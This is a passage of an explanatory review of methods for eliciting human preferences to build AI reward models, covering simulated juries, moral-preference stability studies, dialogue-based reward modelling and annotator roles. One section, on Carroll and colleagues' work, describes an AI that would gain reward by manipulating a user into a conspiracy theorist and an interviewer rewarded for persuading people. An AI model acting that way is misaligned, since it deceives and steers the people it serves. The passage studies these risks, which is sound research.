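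Scoring statements by low perplexity can also favor bland writing, because any language model assigns high probability to familiar phrases. In another test, the system combined the views of 41 people on how to improve Bowling Green and the surrounding county in Kentucky. Beam search got the best score with a statement about affordable housing, public transport, mental health, better roads and being "inclusive and welcoming". That statement left out high-speed internet, which came first in both of the other methods' statements. The Habermas Machine's statement had the worst score, but it was the only one to mention traffic cameras, arts education and tenants' rights.

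The Habermas Machine passed a test in which group members rated its statements themselves. The new statements have not yet been tested this way, and Blair and Larson recommend treating them for now as contributions to a discussion, not as binding decisions.

### Juries whose members change

All of these systems record people's values at one time, but Freedman is concerned with what happens as values change. If researchers had built a powerful AI in 1956 and aligned it with the values of the day, people would now find its values repressive, and its widespread use might have slowed moral change. Retraining a large model every time values shift would be expensive.

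In Freedman's system, Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, a language model generates several answers to a question, a jury of low-rank personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Developers update the jury without changing the language model, by asking new people some of the original comparison questions and fitting only those people's personal weights.

Freedman's jurors were entirely simulated. She described each juror by six weights, for concerns such as care, equality, authority and purity, and set the typical weights for people in the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by hand. For instance, three-quarters of the 16th-century jurors were "traditionalists" and 70% of the 21st-century ones were "progressives". Claude Opus 5 wrote the candidate answers, and separate copies of it rated them on the six concerns. Each juror then made 20 comparisons, and the system used these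 to estimate the juror's weights. The estimated reward models ordered 86 to 91% of pairs of answers correctly.

Freedman compared four voting rules. Plurality counts only first choices. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. The Borda count gives each answer points based on its rank on each ballot, and Copeland's method picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head votes. She prefers instant runoff because language models tend to produce clusters of near-identical answers, which don't split the vote under this rule.

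One question was whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men. The table shows the most frequent winner over 200 random juries of 30:

| Jury | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | No, God set men over women | Same | Same | Same |
| 20th century | Extend the vote, since women earned it in the war | Same | Same | Same |
| 21st century | Yes, without conditions | Same | Same | Same |
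| Ten from each | No, God set men over women | No, God set men over women | Extend the vote | Extend the vote |

The winners from single centuries aren't very informative because, as Freedman acknowledges, they largely follow from the weights she chose. Mixed juries are more informative because they denied women equal rights under two rules and gave them the vote under the other two. Their most frequent winners also won only 55 to 67% of the draws, so a different draw of jurors could change the result even under the same rule.

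The question about witchcraft shows how far the simulation is from history. Under every rule, the simulated 20th-century jury most often chose an answer in favour of the state punishing witches. The mixed jury chose the same answer. The reward models added up scores for concerns like purity and authority, and the answer scored well on those. The models could not account for the fact that few people in Europe or America believed in witches by the 20th century.

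To keep the jury up to date, Freedman proposes a sliding window. Developers recruit new jurors at regular intervals and remove those who joined more than a set number of intervals ago. She proves that the distance between the jury's values and the population's is at most

$$\text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}$$

where $\omega$ is the number of intervals in the window and $\delta$ is the most that the population's values can shift in one interval. On this scale, two people with exactly opposite preferences are 2 apart. If values shift by up to 0.1 a year, a five-year window adds at most 0.2 to the distance and a ten-year window adds 0.45. A longer window also means more jurors and so a smaller sampling error, and developers would have to balance the two.

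The bound covers only the concerns the shared basis functions can express. If people came to care about something new, the system would miss it, as it would miss Ruth's rule about returned visits, and the bound would not include the resulting error. Interviewing some of the new jurors might reveal the gap, but developers would then have to learn new basis functions, which is the resource-intensive step the system is designed to avoid.

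## Are the preferences people state stable and accurate?

People's stated preferences are very stable in easy cases and less stable in hard ones. In hard cases, the most detailed studies found that people depart from their usual answer 10 to 14% of the time. People can say fairly accurately what matters to them, but they are less accurate in describing how they combine those considerations into a decision.

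### The same kidney dilemma, up to twenty times

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 such choices, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices recurred in every session. In the larger of the two studies, they appeared twice per session, so a participant could face the same dilemma twenty times. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' positions to make the repeats harder to notice.

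This was one of the hard cases:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Participants chose Patient A 53% of the time. The researchers measured each person's stability on a case as the share of their answers that matched the one they gave most often. Someone who chose A 14 times out of 20 would be 70% stable. Average stability was 86% for this case and 86% and 88% for the other two hard cases. For the three easy cases, where nearly everyone agreed, it was at least 99%. Only five of the 52 people analysed always gave the same answer to each of the six cases.

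The smaller study, with 19 people, had only one case that divided participants, and stability there was 90%. (The paper's abstract puts instability on controversial cases at 10 to 18%, but the detailed results show 10 to 14%.)

These figures slightly overstate people's consistency, because the researchers worked out each person's usual answer from the same answers they were scoring. Someone who chose twenty answers by coin flip would match their own more common answer about 59% of the time.

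*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar results in a larger retest of 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Average instability ranged from 6 to 20%, and was again higher when some facts favoured one choice and others favoured another.

### Two models of the same person

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time on average, and models of two different people agreed 73% of the time.

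This comparison understates how much more people resemble themselves than strangers, because the models of different people had learned from all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person had learned from one session each. With only 60 answers to learn from, two models will disagree somewhat even if the person answers consistently. The researchers estimated this effect by having a program answer the same questions with a fixed rule, and its session models agreed 89% of the time. Small samples can therefore account for about 11 of the 20 points of disagreement between models of the same person, and people's own inconsistency may account for the other nine. This estimate is rough, since a real person's way of deciding may be harder to learn than the program's rule.

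In the larger retest, Keswani and colleagues sorted participants by how steady their answers and fitted models were. Individual neural networks had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people below the median on both measures than for people above the median on both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. For the least steady group, models fitted to one session also tended to get worse as more questions passed.

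### The accuracy ceiling

Instability limits how well any reward model can score, however good it is. Suppose a share $d$ of Ruth's answers depart from her usual one. Two of her answers to the same case match if both are usual or both are departures, which happens with probability

$$(1-d)^2 + d^2$$

If $d$ is 10%, this comes to 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. A model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90% of the time. No model that sees only the case can do better, because nothing in the case indicates when she will depart from her usual answer.

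Departures also make a model look worse than it is. If a model predicts Ruth's usual answer with probability $m$, and its mistakes are unrelated to her departures, its measured accuracy is

$$a = m(1-d) + (1-m)d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{a-d}{1-2d}$$

IRDA's models scored 65% in the self-driving car study. If participants there departed from their usual answers 10% of the time, the models would have predicted about 69% of those usual answers, so instability can't explain most of the shortfall. A neural network also scored 79% on the same people's answers, which would have been very unlikely if instability had capped accuracy near 65%. It's harder to tell how much instability mattered in the farm study, because no method scored above 68% and nobody labelled the same trajectory twice.

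Untypical verdicts are an additional problem for a verbal reward model because it learns from so few examples. If 10% of a person's verdicts are untypical, there is a 34% chance that at least one of four examples will be. IRDA makes this more likely by asking about cases where its model's predictions are uncertain, since many of these will be close calls for the person too. Ruth's explanation might reveal that a verdict was a slip, but she might equally come up with a good reason for it, which the model would then apply to other cases.

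### Why an answer changes

An answer can change for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different response from whoever is building the reward model:

| Cause | Pattern in the answers | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Odd answers appear even in easy cases | Include questions with obvious answers, and repeat some questions straight away | Discard careless answers or average over repeats |
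| Real indifference | Answers vary only when the options are close | Offer "no preference", then make one option slightly better | Record a tie |
| A changed mind | The answer switches and stays switched | Show the person both answers and ask which they stand by | Use the later answer |
| Wording or order | The answer follows the format of the question | Assign formats at random and compare | Ask in several formats |

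Inattention doesn't explain much of the instability in the kidney studies. People were almost perfectly consistent on easy cases, and on hard cases they took longer to give unusual answers than their usual ones (13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for the dilemma above). Participants in the larger study also had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated cases. But the researchers had excluded sessions in which people failed attention checks, and ordinary annotators may be less careful.

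There is stronger evidence that people's answers are less stable when the choice is close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact, and used the weights to score the two patients. Answers were more stable when the scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43 across the hard cases. The number of facts on which the patients differed mattered less. In one of the easy cases, the patients differed on all five facts, and people's answers were still 99% stable.

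A close call may mean that Ruth considers the two patients equal or that she can't work out how to compare them. Asking her again with Patient A gaining an extra year of life could help to show which. If she was indifferent, the extra year should decide it, but if she couldn't compare the patients, she may still waver. A tie is still an awkward answer because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the patients themselves aren't indifferent. It may also be hard to teach a model when to give one. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares language models' choices with people's, reports that fine-tuning made models express indecision more often, but they still misjudged when it was appropriate.

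Someone who changes their mind can get the same stability score as someone who wavers at random. A person who answers A in the first five sessions and B in the last five scores 50%, and so does a person who alternates between them. Researchers have to look at the order of the answers to tell the two apart. In the larger retest, models of the same person agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12), so some people's views probably did change. The sessions covered only days, though, and views could change much more over years.

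Some participants also relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired. A reward model should follow the change in the first case and probably ignore it in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which it was from choices alone and need people's reasons.

Neither study provides much evidence about the effect of wording, because the question stayed the same throughout. Retests generally have this weakness. If researchers had only repeated the choice of bets in Slovic's casino experiment, they might have found perfectly steady answers and never discovered that asking people to price the bets gave a different result.

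### Can people say how they decide?

Asking people for their reasons helps only if they know them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people are sometimes unaware that something influenced their response, and concluded that they may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. On this view, when Ruth explains a verdict, she infers a plausible cause, much as an observer would. A language model might then be able to guess her explanation without asking her.

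The article became one of the most cited in its field, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no research programme was continuing its work.

More recent evidence is more favorable to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as size or the quality of the plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films.

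Many people had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these people still left correlations of 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Other participants who saw all of someone's choices were less accurate about that person's weights and methods than the person was, which suggests that people have some inside knowledge of how they choose.

Morris and colleagues also think that earlier studies underestimated people's accuracy by assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes. Only 40% of their participants did so, and the rest took shortcuts, such as considering only the most important attribute. People were worse at reporting these shortcuts than at reporting how much weight they gave each attribute. The standardised relationship between what people reported and what they did was about 0.25 for shortcuts and 0.5 to 0.7 for weights.

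This is encouraging for verbal reward models, but the participants had an easier task than Ruth. They had just made 100 choices, and the researchers gave them a list of attributes to rate. Ruth watches three or four videos and has to name the criteria herself.

### Explanations compared with decisions

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews closer to Ruth's situation. Interviewers asked 20 people which facts should matter in allocating a kidney, then had them decide three cases aloud. Two of the cases came from the dilemmas that had produced unstable answers in the earlier kidney studies.

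Four people changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant while discussing it, and six were unsure of some decisions. One participant had ruled out the patients' future working hours but then considered them "even though I said that shouldn't matter", because working seemed to indicate a good quality of life. A reward model based only on this person's first statement would have missed a consideration they later used.

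Most participants said that giving weights to the facts came closest to how they decided, but they couldn't provide precise weights. Their reasons for particular decisions were more informative. For example, one person considered whether a patient had dependents, not how many, because they thought the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Half of the participants used thresholds or other adjustments of this kind. A model that adds a fixed amount for each dependent can't represent this person's rule. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) describes a model that learns from each person's choices how they adjust the raw facts before comparing patients.

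The interviews covered only three decisions per person, so they can't show how well stated rules predict choices in general. The larger retest adds a little evidence, because participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each fact had influenced them. People with the most stable answers gave ratings furthest from their fitted weights, apparently because they used only a few facts but reported using more. The difference was only borderline significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the facts instead of rating them. Still, it is a reason not to assume that consistent people describe their own criteria well.

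If Ruth says garbage matters more than boundaries but her verdicts put boundaries first, either her description or her verdicts could be mistaken. A test that scores the model against her verdicts will always treat the description as mistaken.

### Does reflection make answers steadier?

Supporters of reflective dialogue could accept all this and reply that unstable answers come from people who haven't yet thought the matter through. Consumer research offers some support for this reply. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes a common middle position, in which people construct preferences when a type of decision is new to them and develop more stable ones with experience.

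In *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences*, Hauser, Dong and Ding (2014) tested whether making demanding decisions helps people learn what they want. Participants stated their preferences for cars or mobile phones in three ways: by making realistic choices, by answering structured questions, and by describing what they wanted in their own words. The order varied between participants. One to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants which cars or phones they would consider, and checked which of the earlier measurements had predicted their answers.

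Challenging choices led to more accurate and longer-lasting measurements. But people who described their preferences before reflecting on them found it harder to describe them well later, even after reflecting. Stating a preference early seems to interfere with later thinking.

This supports reflection, but not necessarily the way IRDA prompts it. IRDA asks Ruth to explain her verdict after the very first video, when she has hardly thought about respect on a farm. The consumer evidence suggests letting her judge a varied set of hard cases before asking for her criteria. Randomly assigning people to one order or the other would be an easy way to test this. The result might not carry over, since people choosing a car will have to live with the choice, and they probably know more about cars than about whether a blue square is behaving respectfully.

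The kidney studies give less reason to think that practice makes people's answers more stable. The least stable participants in the larger retest kept using many facts and showed no sign of settling on a simpler approach, even though those who finished had made 300 choices. People who took longer to decide were also slightly less stable, though hard cases could easily cause both the delay and the instability. None of these participants had anyone to discuss their reasons with, so the studies don't rule out a benefit from dialogue.

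Hard cases can also make people's preferences look less stable than they are. *The Synthesis of Preference* argues that many real-world preferences are stable, and that laboratory experiments risk exaggerating how much people construct their preferences on the spot. Most decisions a household assistant makes for Ruth may resemble the easy kidney cases, where people were consistent 99% of the time.

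The retests described here all asked people to make the same choices again, and none repeated an interview with a language model. Each IRDA participant had only one conversation, so the results can't show whether a second would have produced the same reward model. A verbal reward model may also make changes in preferences harder to notice, because it keeps applying what Ruth said in the interview even if she has wavered since.

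To find out, researchers could interview Ruth twice, two weeks apart, build a reward model from each interview, and have both models judge the same trajectories. They would also need Ruth's labels from both dates, and repeated runs of the first model to measure how much the language model varies by itself. Suppose her labels agree 82% of the time, repeated runs agree 95%, and the models from the two interviews agree only 65%. Most of the extra disagreement would then come from what the two conversations happened to cover.

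## Does the conversation change the values it records?

A conversation can change the values it records, at least briefly. In an experiment from September 2026, chatting with an AI for up to ten minutes shifted people's value priorities, but the shift had largely faded by the next task. Nobody seems to have measured how much an interview used to build a reward model changes the judgements the model is meant to reproduce.

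### Criteria that came from the system

Blair and colleagues wanted IRDA to change some people's minds. They based it partly on a framework for technology that encourages reflection, and the deepest level of reflection they used involves challenging people's assumptions and transforming their understanding.

Many farming participants began with a simple definition of respect, such as staying in one's own orchard. In the interviews, at least five of the 21 credited the system's suggestions with clarifying or changing their definition. Participants also credited the videos. In the car study, one person said they had needed new criteria when their old ones resulted in a tie, a need that didn't depend on any suggestion.

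The system may have been the first to suggest some of the 12 criteria for respect. In the researchers' sample message, it invites the user to consider whether the agent "helps pick up garbage" and whether it "steals apples from other agents", and both are among the 12. People's definitions still differed, although offering everyone similar suggestions would tend to make them more alike. But the list of criteria doesn't show what people thought about respect before they talked to the system.

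### Good listening or successful suggestion?

IRDA's participants labelled trajectories only after the dialogue, so their labels can't show whether a suggestion reminded them of something they cared about or gave them a new criterion. The reward model's accuracy can't show this either, because the model has the whole conversation in its prompt. In both cases it applies the suggested criterion and matches the later labels.

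A rough calculation shows how much persuasion it would take to explain the whole gain in the farming study, from 59% to 68%. Suppose the baseline model would have predicted people's original verdicts 68% of the time, and the dialogue then reversed a share $s$ of those verdicts. Against the new verdicts, the baseline would score

$$0.68(1-s) + 0.32s = 0.68 - 0.36s$$

which equals 59% when $s$ is 0.25. The dialogue would have had to reverse a quarter of all verdicts. If only five of the 21 people had changed their minds, even reversing every one of their verdicts would fall just short of that.

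So persuasion probably wasn't the whole explanation, but it could still have been a large part of it. People don't always notice when something has influenced them, so more than five people may have changed. A suggestion could also make Ruth easier to predict, because a criterion that a language model proposes is probably one that a language model can recognise in a trajectory, unlike some of the vaguer reasons she might have had before.

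### Ten minutes with a chatbot

*Deflecting the Value Compass* gives the best evidence so far on whether a conversation with no persuasive purpose can change people's values. The researchers preregistered the study and randomly assigned 200 US adults to four groups of 50. Each person completed three rounds in a single session, which typically took about 29 minutes. In every round, they read a real dilemma posted online, wrote advice, and rated from 1 to 6 how closely each of 19 short descriptions of people matched them.

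The dilemmas set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, a person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying with a partner in the city they both liked. The questionnaire similarly contrasted personal focus with social focus. Personal focus combined openness to change with self-enhancement, which covers values such as achievement. Social focus combined concern for others with conservation, which covers values such as security. The researchers first subtracted each person's average rating, so someone who rated everything 5 would not appear to have stronger priorities than someone who rated everything 3.

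The groups differed only in the second round. Three groups discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. All three chatbots had the same instructions to help the person think without advocating any values or recommending a decision. The control group read about 350 words of AI-written text in the same chat window. The text restated considerations already in the dilemma, and participants couldn't reply to it.

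The researchers compared how much each chat group's personal-focus score $\mu$ changed between rounds 1 and 2 with how much the control group's changed:

$$\text{shift} = (\mu_{\text{chat},2} - \mu_{\text{chat},1}) - (\mu_{\text{control},2} - \mu_{\text{control},1})$$

| Chatbot | Shift toward personal focus | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 points | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 points | 0.46 |
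| Gemini | 0.31 points | 0.37 |

Most of the shift came from self-enhancement. People rated personal success as more like them, but their ratings of concern for others barely fell.

In the third round, everyone considered a new dilemma without AI. The chat groups' scores were within 0.1 points of the control group's, after adjusting for each group's starting scores, and none of the differences was statistically significant. About a third of the narrowing in the gap came from the control group's scores rising, and the rest from the chat groups' scores falling.

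People moved in the same direction, but they didn't detectably become more alike in which values they ranked highest or in the advice they wrote. Their advice reused more words and ideas from their own chatbot's messages than from another person's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. By the third round, people in the chat groups did differ less in how sharply they separated their high priorities from their low ones.

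Participants' opinions of the chatbots didn't significantly predict how much their values changed, so asking Ruth whether she liked or trusted the interviewer might not reveal whether it had influenced her.

The chat groups spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second round than the control group, so extra thinking time may have caused some of the shift. The study also measured broad values, not judgements about particular behaviour. IRDA's suggestions are more specific, since they describe what Ruth might count as respect, and their effect could be larger or more lasting. *Deflecting the Value Compass* cites an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats produced no change.

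Even a brief shift in priorities matters for a verbal reward model. If Ruth's priorities are back to normal by the evening, the model will still be based on what she said in the afternoon.

A small shift could also change a group's choice if everyone moves in the same direction. This is plausible with a single interviewer, because each chatbot in the experiment gave different people much the same replies. If 55 people put boundaries first and 45 put garbage first, an interviewer that led six of the 55 to put garbage first would reverse the majority.

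### Training an AI on preferences it can change

Nobody had trained these chatbots to change people's values, but some ways of training an AI to satisfy people would reward it for doing so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem by letting the AI's actions change the person's reward function as well as the world.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out not wanting to see them, and his original self scores each showing at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and that later self scores each further showing at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 to both selves, three steps come out as follows:

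| Who does the judging | Always show them | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was originally | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |

An AI that maximises the total of Bob's satisfaction over time will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because the later rewards outweigh his initial objection. An AI that looked only one step ahead would not change his beliefs. But planning less far ahead doesn't always help. Clickbait brings an immediate reward and loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system is more likely to use it.

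Suppose Ruth objects when the blue agent crosses a boundary to clear garbage, but the agent does it anyway and explains why. The explanation persuades her, and she approves from then on. Her case has the same reward numbers and exactly the same mathematical structure as Bob's, yet many people would say that she simply changed her mind for a good reason. We can't distinguish help from manipulation by reward numbers alone because, as Carroll and colleagues point out more generally, a different story can make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics.

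They define influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with the AI and how they would develop if it did nothing. If $\theta_t$ is the person's state of mind at step $t$, a policy $\pi$ influences them when

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \text{inaction})$$

A good teacher influences students by this definition, so it identifies influence without saying whether it is bad.

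The researchers compare eight ways to decide whose judgement should count. Two of them resemble choices in IRDA. Scoring the reward model against labels from after the dialogue counts only the participant's later judgement. An AI trained this way can increase its reward by manipulating the person, even over a single step, because the person judges it only after it has changed them.

Blair and colleagues didn't train their interviewer to raise the accuracy score, so it had no such incentive. But training an interviewer that way on real people would reward it for making someone like Ruth easier to predict, whether by understanding her or by persuading her. Training on simulated users with fixed preferences would avoid this incentive, because nothing the interviewer said could change what they wanted.

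A reward model built from one interview and never updated reflects only the values the person held at the time, and it can lock the person into them. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on what a user wants at the start. If the user endorses unhealthy ways of thinking at that point, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

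Their most cautious proposal allows the AI to act only if every possible self would consider the result at least as good as inaction. For every state of mind $\theta$, with $R_\theta$ as the reward function that goes with it, the policy must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t R_\theta\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{inaction}}\left[\sum_t R_\theta\right]$$

This protects Bob, because his original self objects to even one showing. With the same numbers, it would also stop the agent from ever changing Ruth's mind about garbage. All eight options either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

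### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond that influence is unavoidable and often good, so designers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it. They propose five limits on how an AI may affect a person over time:

- **Inner coherence:** it shouldn't create too much conflict between someone's immediate wants, goals and deeper values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, the person should approve of what happened.
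- **Bounded influence:** their preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the AI shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when it is unclear what someone wants, the AI should keep their options open.

To measure influence, they compare a person's expected preferences with the AI to those under a baseline. If $\Delta_t$ is the distance between the two at step $t$, the system must satisfy

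$$\Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B$$

Suppose Ruth would put 20% of her weight on garbage throughout an interview without suggestions. With suggestions, she puts 30% on it after the first exchange, 50% after the second and 60% after the third. The distances from her baseline are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, for a total of 0.8. If $\delta_{\max}$ were 0.35, the third exchange would exceed the limit. Kanwal and Tran intend this limit to control the speed of change, but the formula restricts distance from the baseline, so Ruth could jump to 50% in the first exchange without exceeding it.

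The measured influence also depends on the baseline. Nearly any new criterion counts as influence when the baseline is no interview, but the same change might count as almost none when the baseline is a thoughtful human interviewer who asks similar questions. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on the context, and suggest a human tutor for education.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as asking Bob's later self, because a conspiracy theorist may be glad somebody showed him the conspiracies. Bounded influence could catch a large change of this kind, but it would also restrict large changes for the better. The paper is a theoretical sketch and leaves open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits, but it identifies one fairly clear kind of steering. If the interviewer misread a video and told Ruth that the agent had taken an apple when it hadn't, any criterion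 she formed in response would rest on a false belief.

### A labelling form has influence too

Supporters of reflective dialogue can reply that there is no untouched set of values to protect. If people form preferences while answering, a form with two buttons shapes them too. Three videos that all feature trespassing will make Ruth think about boundaries, even if nobody raises the subject. Kanwal and Tran write that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation."

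This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that labels collected without dialogue are neutral. Dialogue even has the advantage of leaving evidence that labels lack, since a researcher can read the transcript and see whether Ruth mentioned garbage before or after the system did.

Someone reading a transcript can see a suggestion without knowing how it affected the person. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, people's priorities shifted even though the chatbots had instructions not to promote any values. A transcript also won't draw attention to considerations the system left out. Both methods influence people, but they may not do so equally, and only an experiment can settle whether they do.

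The reply also leaves open what would count as helping Ruth reflect. One reasonable standard is that her final definition should depend on her own response to the considerations, not on which ones the system mentioned first. Suppose one interviewer starts with garbage and another with returned visits, but each eventually covers both topics. If Ruth would reach the same definition either way, the suggestions probably helped her work out what she thought. If she would adopt whichever consideration came first, the interviewer is choosing for her, even if nobody intended that.

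This standard could miss a bias that both interviewers share. IRDA's sample suggestions use the words "helps" and "steals", which imply that the behaviour is good or bad. "Enters other orchards to collect garbage" and "takes apples from other orchards" would describe the same behaviour more neutrally. An experiment should therefore vary the wording of suggestions as well as their order.

### Tests that could settle it

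The most basic test is to collect labels before and after the dialogue, using different but comparable trajectories so that people can't repeat their earlier answers. *Deflecting the Value Compass* did the equivalent with value questionnaires.

Some answers would change even without a conversation, as they did in the kidney studies, and giving the first set of labels could itself make people think. The experiment would therefore need a control group that labelled everything but had no dialogue. The IRDA studies had no such group.

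Adding a third set of labels two weeks later would help to separate three explanations for a reward model's accuracy:

| What the dialogue did | Match with earlier labels | Match with labels straight afterwards | Match after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed what Ruth already thought | High | High | High |
| Changed her mind lastingly | Lower | High | High |
| Shifted her views briefly | Lower | High | Lower |

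*Deflecting the Value Compass* followed people only through the next task in the same session. Teng and colleagues' two-week result concerned deliberate persuasion, not value elicitation.

A lasting change could still be the result of steering. To test this, researchers could randomly choose which of the 12 criteria the system suggests to each person. If people who heard about garbage still gave it more weight two weeks later than people who heard about something else, the choice of suggestion would have affected their values. The researchers could then present the criteria each group had missed. If the groups' definitions became similar, the first suggestions had mostly reminded people of things they cared about, but if the definitions remained different, the system's choice of what to mention first had shaped them. No one seems to have run this test on a system that turns dialogue into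 a reward model.

Blair and colleagues could begin to test this without recruiting anyone. Their transcripts show who first mentioned each criterion, and they have 50 labels from each participant. If the criteria the system introduced predicted people's labels just as well as the criteria people introduced themselves, this would show that people used the suggestions, but not whether they would have used the same criteria without hearing them.

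## When should a person's stated preferences not settle what an AI does?

A person's stated preferences shouldn't settle what an AI does when other people bear the consequences, when the question has a factual answer, or when the preferences are a poor guide to the person's own interests. They should usually settle matters such as tone, where nobody else has much at stake. Many cases fall in between, and someone has to decide how to treat them.

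Better interviews wouldn't remove this problem. Suppose a man named Tom thinks it is respectful to take a neighbour's ripe apples because they would otherwise rot. He has thought the matter over and would say the same next year, and his reward model predicts every judgement he would make. When the blue agent reaches a neighbour's tree, the model gives taking the fruit a high score, but we still don't know whether the agent should take it.

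### What Tom's answer is for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that people's judgements can play in training an AI and argues that developers often mix them up.

On the extension model, annotators answer as they think the designers would, because the designers don't have time to judge every case. If the designers think taking apples is disrespectful, Tom's answer is a mistake and they have no reason to keep it. Coyne's clearest example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they marked annotators down for agreeing with them less than 75% of the time.

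On the evidence model, Tom's answer gives the designers a reason to believe something. If they want to know whether the neighbour minds losing the apples, the neighbour is a much better source than Tom. Tom's answer is one data point about what the community considers respectful, so for that question they should record how many people share his view, even if it is only one in twenty, rather than discard his answer as an outlier.

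On the authority model, the annotators' decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the decision is wrong, much as a legislature's vote does. Coyne thinks a lone annotator can't have this authority, but a random or representative group might have some, provided the designers agree to be bound by its decision. Tom would get one vote, and even the whole group's decision would have to be a reasonable view of what "respect" means.

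Tom's definition therefore doesn't settle the matter under any of the three. A personal reward model could be seen as a kind of extension with Tom in the designers' place, since it applies his judgement to cases he hasn't seen. But that explains only whose judgement the model copies. Even if Tom owns the agent, that doesn't entitle him to decide what happens to apples he doesn't own.

The wording of the question matters too. IRDA asked people whether the agent was being respectful, and Coyne points out that such short questions fit all three models. Someone could think that taking unwanted apples isn't disrespectful and still want the agent programmed never to do it. Researchers who want people to decide what the agent may do have to ask them about that directly.

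Coyne recommends choosing a model separately for each kind of question:

| Question | Suggested role for annotators | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with some evidence about customers | There is no correct answer, and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds |
| Is its advice about a medicine's dosage right? | Evidence about facts | The answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion |
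| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence about community standards | The community's views determine the answer |
| Should it say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Authority | The result is a fact, but whether to refuse is a question of democratic legitimacy |

### The case for serving each person separately

Coyne leaves style mainly to the company, while Gârbacea would leave it to the user. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the AI learns to be direct, and the 40% get a worse product.

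Following the majority suits fewer people as the number of qualities grows. Suppose people also split 60 to 40 on formality and on detail, and the three preferences are unrelated. An AI that follows the majority on each quality will match only about 22% of people (0.6³) on all three.

This is a strong argument about style. Gârbacea goes further and describes personalisation as a Pareto improvement, in which some users gain and none lose. That may be true of formality, but this definition leaves out people who aren't users. If the agent adapts to Tom, he gains apples that his neighbour loses.

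She also appeals to Arrow's theorem. She accepts that its formal conditions don't carry over directly to reward models, and concludes more loosely that no way of pooling preferences is neutral about values. That seems right, but personalisation isn't neutral either, because it gives each user full control over their own AI, including how it affects everyone else.

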